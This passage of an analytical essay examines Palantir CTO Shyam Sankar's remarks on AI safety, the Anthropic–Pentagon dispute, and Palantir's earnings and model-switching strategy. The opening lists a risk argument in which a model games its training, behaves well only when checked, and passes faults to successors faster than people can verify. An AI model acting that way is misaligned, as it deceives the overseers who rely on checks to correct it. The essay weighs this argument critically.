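2. The model may therefore learn to get high scores in ways that the developers did not intend. If it behaves well whenever they check, they may not notice.
3. If that model then does much of the work on its successor, it could pass the fault on or make it worse.
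4. As the models become more capable and work faster, people can check less of what they do. A fault that was a nuisance in a weak model might then be dangerous, and harder to correct.

This is an answer to Sankar's question about where the leap would come from, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely. The first two steps describe a familiar problem with training, but the last two depend on how quickly models improve one another and whether methods of checking them keep up. A reasonable sceptic could think progress will be gradual enough for developers to find the faults in time.

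Sankar's evidence from the nurse and the parts maker does not bear on this argument. They can say whether today's software helps them, and it may well, but they can't tell whether a future model will pursue the right goals. "Doomsday cult" is also a poor description of people who think catastrophe is only possible. Kanchwala reports that one lab employee who backed Coxon put the chance at more than 10%. An engineer who thought a plane had a 10% chance of crashing would try to ground it.

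Douthat suggested that Sankar had his own reason to doubt the warnings, because Palantir has to decide who gets a powerful technology, and those decisions are easier to live with if the stakes are limited. Sankar replied that he spends every day building things that inform his view. Palantir also has a commercial interest in that view. Sankar compared AI models to electricity, and said that the valuable part was the machine tools that ran on it. If he is right, companies like Palantir will be the ones that make AI useful. If AGI arrives and can connect a customer's data by itself, Palantir's software may be worth much less. This interest doesn't make him wrong, and a longing for religion wouldn't make the researchers wrong either.

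Sankar's position on autonomous weapons was closer to Amodei's than his tone suggested. He told Douthat that there would always be a human "on the loop", and that he did not think machines could do the job well without one. This resembles Amodei's objection. But Sankar added that since the 1970s fighter jets have fired missiles that guide themselves to the target, and argued that AI changes the degree of autonomy, not the kind. His argument supports the Pentagon's complaint that nobody could say exactly where Anthropic's exception began.

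### The complaint about a small group

Sankar's best argument doesn't depend on anyone's religion. He wrote that the people and institutions fighting over AI agree on only one thing about the future, that "you should not be in control of it". A few companies decide how quickly to build a technology that their own staff say could kill everyone. The public would share the danger but has no vote on their plans.

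Some people who disagree with Sankar about much else say something similar. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, supports AI research but objects to the "eccentric way this small group of companies" is going about it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. New money could strengthen the movement's position. Pirate Wires estimates that once the big labs go public, well over $100 billion of their equity could become available for philanthropy, and expects much of it to go to causes that effective altruists favour.

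However, Williams and Sankar draw opposite lessons from this closeness. Sankar fears that effective altruists will restrict the public's access to AI, while Williams fears that they will fail to stop the companies. Both could be partly right, because a movement with friends in the labs and money for lobbying might win rules that leave those labs in charge.

The comparison with Lenin's vanguard fits the safety campaigners less well. The lab employees who signed the July statement asked an elected government, which was free to refuse, to slow their companies down. If the problem is that a few private companies set the pace for everyone, public rules binding all of them are an obvious remedy, and many of the people Sankar attacks want such rules.

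## The interview of 29 October 2026: "I don't regret it"

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published his interview with Sankar on 29 October 2026 under the title *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar About the AI Religious War*. In a one-line summary, he said it covered AI's spread and safety, the forward-deployed engineer, and what the battle in tech is really about. Neither the title nor the summary mentions Anthropic or the Pentagon, so the remark that made the news was probably a small part of the conversation.

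The news site The Next Web reported the remark on 1 November. According to Constantin, Thompson pointed out that Anthropic had served US national security agencies through Palantir, and asked whether Sankar regretted that. Sankar agreed that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle". "I don't regret it," he said. "We still work with Anthropic." He added that Palantir works with "both frontier labs".

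The Next Web's headline says that Sankar doesn't regret "working with Anthropic", but Thompson asked more narrowly about the arrangement that took Claude to national security agencies. Palantir could have sold Claude to insurers without upsetting the Pentagon. Sankar was therefore saying that he didn't regret the part of the partnership that had caused the trouble.

Thompson had not taken Anthropic's side in the dispute. In March, he summed up his view in *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, calling the company's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable". Sankar had an easy opening to blame Anthropic but didn't take it.

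### "Stuck in the middle"

As a description of Palantir's contracts, this is fair, since Palantir could not give the Pentagon rights to Claude that Anthropic had withheld.

But "stuck" also suggests that Palantir did nothing to bring the trouble on itself, which is less certain. A Palantir executive may have made the quarrel worse by telling the Pentagon about Anthropic's question after the Venezuela raid. Palantir also chose to bring Claude onto classified networks in 2024, which gave it a better product to sell but also the risk that its supplier and its customer would fall out.

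Palantir's opinions were closer to the Pentagon's side. Karp had supported the Pentagon on surveillance, Sankar is an Army Reserve officer, and Palantir does not try to control how the government uses its own software.

Sankar also told Thompson that many of the parties probably did not handle the dispute well. Constantin does not report which ones he meant. Only about four parties were involved (Anthropic, the Pentagon, the White House and Palantir), so "many" can hardly mean Anthropic alone. He was probably including the government, which is notable for an executive with so much government business. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which had no basis in statute, would have given him good grounds to do so. Anthropic could be faulted for criticising the Pentagon publicly while the two were still negotiating. But the comment is so general that almost anyone involved could agree with it.

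### What Sankar does not regret

His answer could be a judgement about business, national security or morality. The business reading fits best, because he supported "I don't regret it" by saying that Palantir still works with Anthropic and with another lab, then described what Palantir had since built for its customers. A supplier would make these points to show that a difficult episode had done no lasting damage.

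Palantir's results are consistent with that. On 2 November it reported revenue of $2.3 billion for July to September, up 96% from a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Revenue from the US government also rose 96%, from $486 million to $953 million. Even if officials held the dispute against Palantir, the government kept buying from it. Revenue from US companies rose 148% to $984 million, passing US government revenue for the first time.

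These figures can't show whether working with Anthropic helped or hurt Palantir, because they don't separate work that uses Claude from work that uses other models. Revenue can also lag behind changes in customers' plans, and total contract value, which measures what customers sign up to pay, rose by only 6%, to $2.9 billion. But the figures do help explain why Sankar might feel relaxed. The US government supplied about 41% of the quarter's revenue and American companies about 43%, so Palantir now has at least as much to lose by disappointing commercial customers who want a particular model as by mildly irritating the government.

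Sankar's answer to Thompson, as Constantin quotes it, mentions no military benefit from Claude. He could have argued on national security grounds that US forces were better off for having had it, since Maven ran on Claude during much of the war with Iran. Stan reported that Sankar had said earlier in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact. He could consistently believe both that Claude helped US forces and that replacing it had no such impact, because a model can be valuable while it has few rivals and easy to replace later.

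There is even less support for reading Sankar's statement as a moral judgment that Anthropic was right to insist on its two exceptions, or that Palantir had a duty to stand by its partner. When he commented on the parties' conduct, he spread the blame and did not say who was right.

Someone can also be content with a past decision without wanting to repeat it on the same terms. Palantir's later work on switching between models suggests that it learned not to rely on a single supplier.

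The remark is fairly weak evidence of Sankar's private opinion, because few executives would say publicly that they regret a product their customers still use. But Sankar isn't known for tact. Less than three weeks before the interview appeared, he had called effective altruism a doomsday cult on national television, so politeness probably would not have stopped him from blaming Anthropic if he had wanted to.

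### Palantir's present work with Anthropic

The best support for Sankar's statement that "We still work with Anthropic" is that Claude for Government, Anthropic's application for federal workers, still ran inside Palantir's approved environment in autumn 2026. His statement would therefore be true even if Palantir's own products stopped using Claude.

The evidence that Palantir's own AI platform (AIP) still uses Claude comes mostly from statements by Palantir's executives. Sankar's remark is the latest example, after Karp's boast in June. The government's designation of Anthropic does not forbid Palantir from using Claude outside Pentagon work.

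Palantir also has good reasons to continue. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) observed in July that Karp was both competing and cooperating with the labs he criticised, and that Palantir does not train frontier models itself. It has to get the most capable models from other companies. Karp called Amodei a "historic figure" and said that he had never seen success like Anthropic's and that few American companies had ever matched its growth. If Anthropic is growing that fast, many of the businesses Palantir wants as customers probably use Claude already. Refusing to offer it would give them a reason to go elsewhere.

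In the answer that Constantin quotes, Sankar did not say which Claude models Palantir offers, which customers use them, or how much money changes hands. A hospital deciding whether to build its patient-record system on Claude through Palantir would want those details. It would also want to know whether it would get new versions as they came out, and what would happen if the companies parted. Sankar's "still" would also be accurate if the partnership were shrinking.

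Palantir may want its customers to rely less on labs such as Anthropic. In August Sankar told investors, "Tokens are the new coal and AIP is the train." He said customers could now "build their own locomotives", meaning AI systems of their own. Constellation Research's *Palantir* took the common theme of his pitch to be that OpenAI and Anthropic are bad for business. It acknowledged that Sankar was promoting his own company, but said corporate technology chiefs were making similar complaints about the cost of tokens.

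Palantir continued this argument on its earnings call of 2 November, four days after the interview. Ryan Taylor, its chief revenue officer and chief legal officer, opened with what the company calls "sovereign AI", in which customers keep control of their data and often of the model as well. 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript, records several of his examples:

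- L3Harris, a defence contractor, trained open-source models further on its own data. Within 48 hours the result outperformed the frontier model it had been using, and preliminary figures showed costs 95% lower.
- Nvidia trained its smallest open model to beat its largest "by a large gap". It can retrain the small one in a couple of hours on a single chip.
- McCarthy Building Companies expects to save 30,000 hours a year by using a version of Nvidia's Nemotron to turn project requirements into contract terms for subcontractors. That is about 15 people's full-time work.

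A small model can plausibly beat a much larger one at a narrow task. A frontier model has learned a great deal about contracts in general but nothing about how McCarthy likes to divide risk with its concrete contractor. McCarthy can collect old project requirements together with the contract terms its lawyers approved, and train a small model to write the terms from the requirements. That model may then write McCarthy's contracts better than the frontier model does, while being worse at nearly everything else.

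Customers with a lot of repetitive work and good records could save money this way. However, Palantir chose which customers to talk about, and Taylor gave no details of the tests. A small model trained on L3Harris's own data could beat a frontier model given only a hasty prompt, but might not beat one that L3Harris had set up carefully. Taylor also did not say whose frontier model L3Harris had been using, so the example is not evidence that L3Harris dropped Claude.

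If many customers follow L3Harris, they will probably keep frontier models for difficult or unusual tasks and move routine work to their own models. Palantir would still work with Anthropic, but Anthropic would get a smaller share of what those customers spend on AI.

### "Both frontier labs"

Sankar did not name the second lab, but he most likely meant OpenAI. People in the industry often pair OpenAI with Anthropic, as Constellation Research did when it summarised his August pitch, and the Pentagon's replacements for Claude include OpenAI's models. Google is also possible, since Palantir works with it in government and the Pentagon uses its models too.

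Whichever lab he meant, "both" implies that only two labs are at the frontier. Yet in his CBS interview on 11 October he had listed three labs whose models the Pentagon was using instead of Claude: xAI, OpenAI and Google. Taken literally, his remark to Thompson would mean that at most one of those three is a frontier lab and that the Pentagon had excluded one of the only two, which would be awkward for a Pentagon contractor to say. But he was speaking off the cuff, and a single word is weak evidence of what he thinks.

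More simply, the phrase can reassure customers who prefer OpenAI that Palantir is not tied to Anthropic, and those who prefer Claude that the dispute did not end Palantir's access to it.

### Switching models after the dispute

Sankar told Thompson that Palantir had worked hard since the dispute to make it safe for customers to switch AI models. The company had good reason to do so, because it had been forced to remove Claude from Maven under a deadline.

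But the dispute probably only sped up something Palantir already wanted. Taylor said on the November call that Palantir had set out its "commoditized cognition thesis" two years earlier. A commodity, such as wheat or copper, is much the same whoever sells it, so the thesis appears to be that AI models will become interchangeable. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic at about the time it set out this thesis, so it seems to have brought Claude to the Pentagon while expecting Claude eventually to be one of several models that could do the job.

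Easier switching weakens Anthropic's bargaining position on price, because customers can leave Claude with less trouble, but it also makes Claude less risky to choose. For example, a manufacturer that sells most of its valves to oil companies and a few to the Navy might hesitate to build its scheduling system on Claude after the events of February, because the government might again try to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic. If the manufacturer also has a tested alternative ready, it can use Claude now and switch later if it must.

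Buyers could judge how well this works in practice by how long a typical switch takes and how many errors customers find afterwards. Sankar's statement that Palantir has worked hard on the problem is believable, but it is about effort rather than results.

### Religion, staff cuts and Chinese models

Sankar himself chose the subject of the "religious war" in the interview's title. He had suggested topics to Thompson in advance, including whether AI safety has become a secular religion under the influence of effective altruism. He answered, "Clearly I think so." Constantin reports Sankar's argument that people who expect AI to produce either a paradise or human extinction deny human agency, and so lose sight of their responsibility to build the technology with care. Sankar said he doesn't mind what anyone believes, but objects when people present such beliefs to the public as technical critiques.

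This is a more careful position than the one he took on CBS. If a researcher says that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, it is reasonable to ask what evidence supports the number. The point about agency is less convincing. Someone who thought that people had no control over the outcome would have little reason to warn them, and most of those who give the warnings want governments or companies to act.

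The distinction between beliefs and technical claims also helps explain how Sankar can mock an outlook common in AI safety and keep doing business with Anthropic. He can judge Claude by how well it works for a customer, whatever he thinks of its developers' opinions.

Sankar said that almost all the customers he has seen using AI mainly to cut staff and costs failed to do even that. The successful ones, he said, want to use AI to win their markets. For example, an insurer that can price policies much faster with AI could dismiss some of its underwriters, or keep them and win business from slower rivals. Sankar's observation suggests that the second plan works better, perhaps because staff are more willing to help improve a system that isn't meant to replace them.

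Sankar has seen many companies try this, so his impression is some evidence. But companies that turn to AI mainly to save money may already be in difficulty, and might have failed with any plan. Palantir also promotes savings when it suits the company. Four days later, Taylor's examples included a 95% cut in costs and 30,000 hours of work saved. Sankar was talking about companies that make savings their main aim, so the two messages are consistent, but a customer who heard both might wonder which to believe.

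Thompson and Sankar also discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for its open-weight models. Sankar said that Palantir does not use DeepSeek's models itself but lets its commercial customers choose their own. If Palantir will let a customer run a model that it avoids using itself, then neither its offering of Claude nor the remark "We still work with Anthropic" is strong evidence of what its leaders think of Anthropic.

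Sankar said that Chinese labs are behind the frontier for now, and he expects them to stop releasing open-weight models once they feel they have reached it. This makes commercial sense, because a lab that gives its models away to win users while it is behind can charge for them once they are among the best in the world. A Chinese lab might still keep releasing open weights to weaken American competitors or to make its technology a standard abroad. Constantin notes that DeepSeek has since released the code for its Super-Agent, but this doesn't test Sankar's prediction, which is about what Chinese labs will do once they catch up.

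If he is right, Palantir's customers would have fewer strong open models to train on their own data and would depend more on American suppliers such as Nvidia. They would still have to pay a frontier lab such as Anthropic for tasks that those models could not handle.
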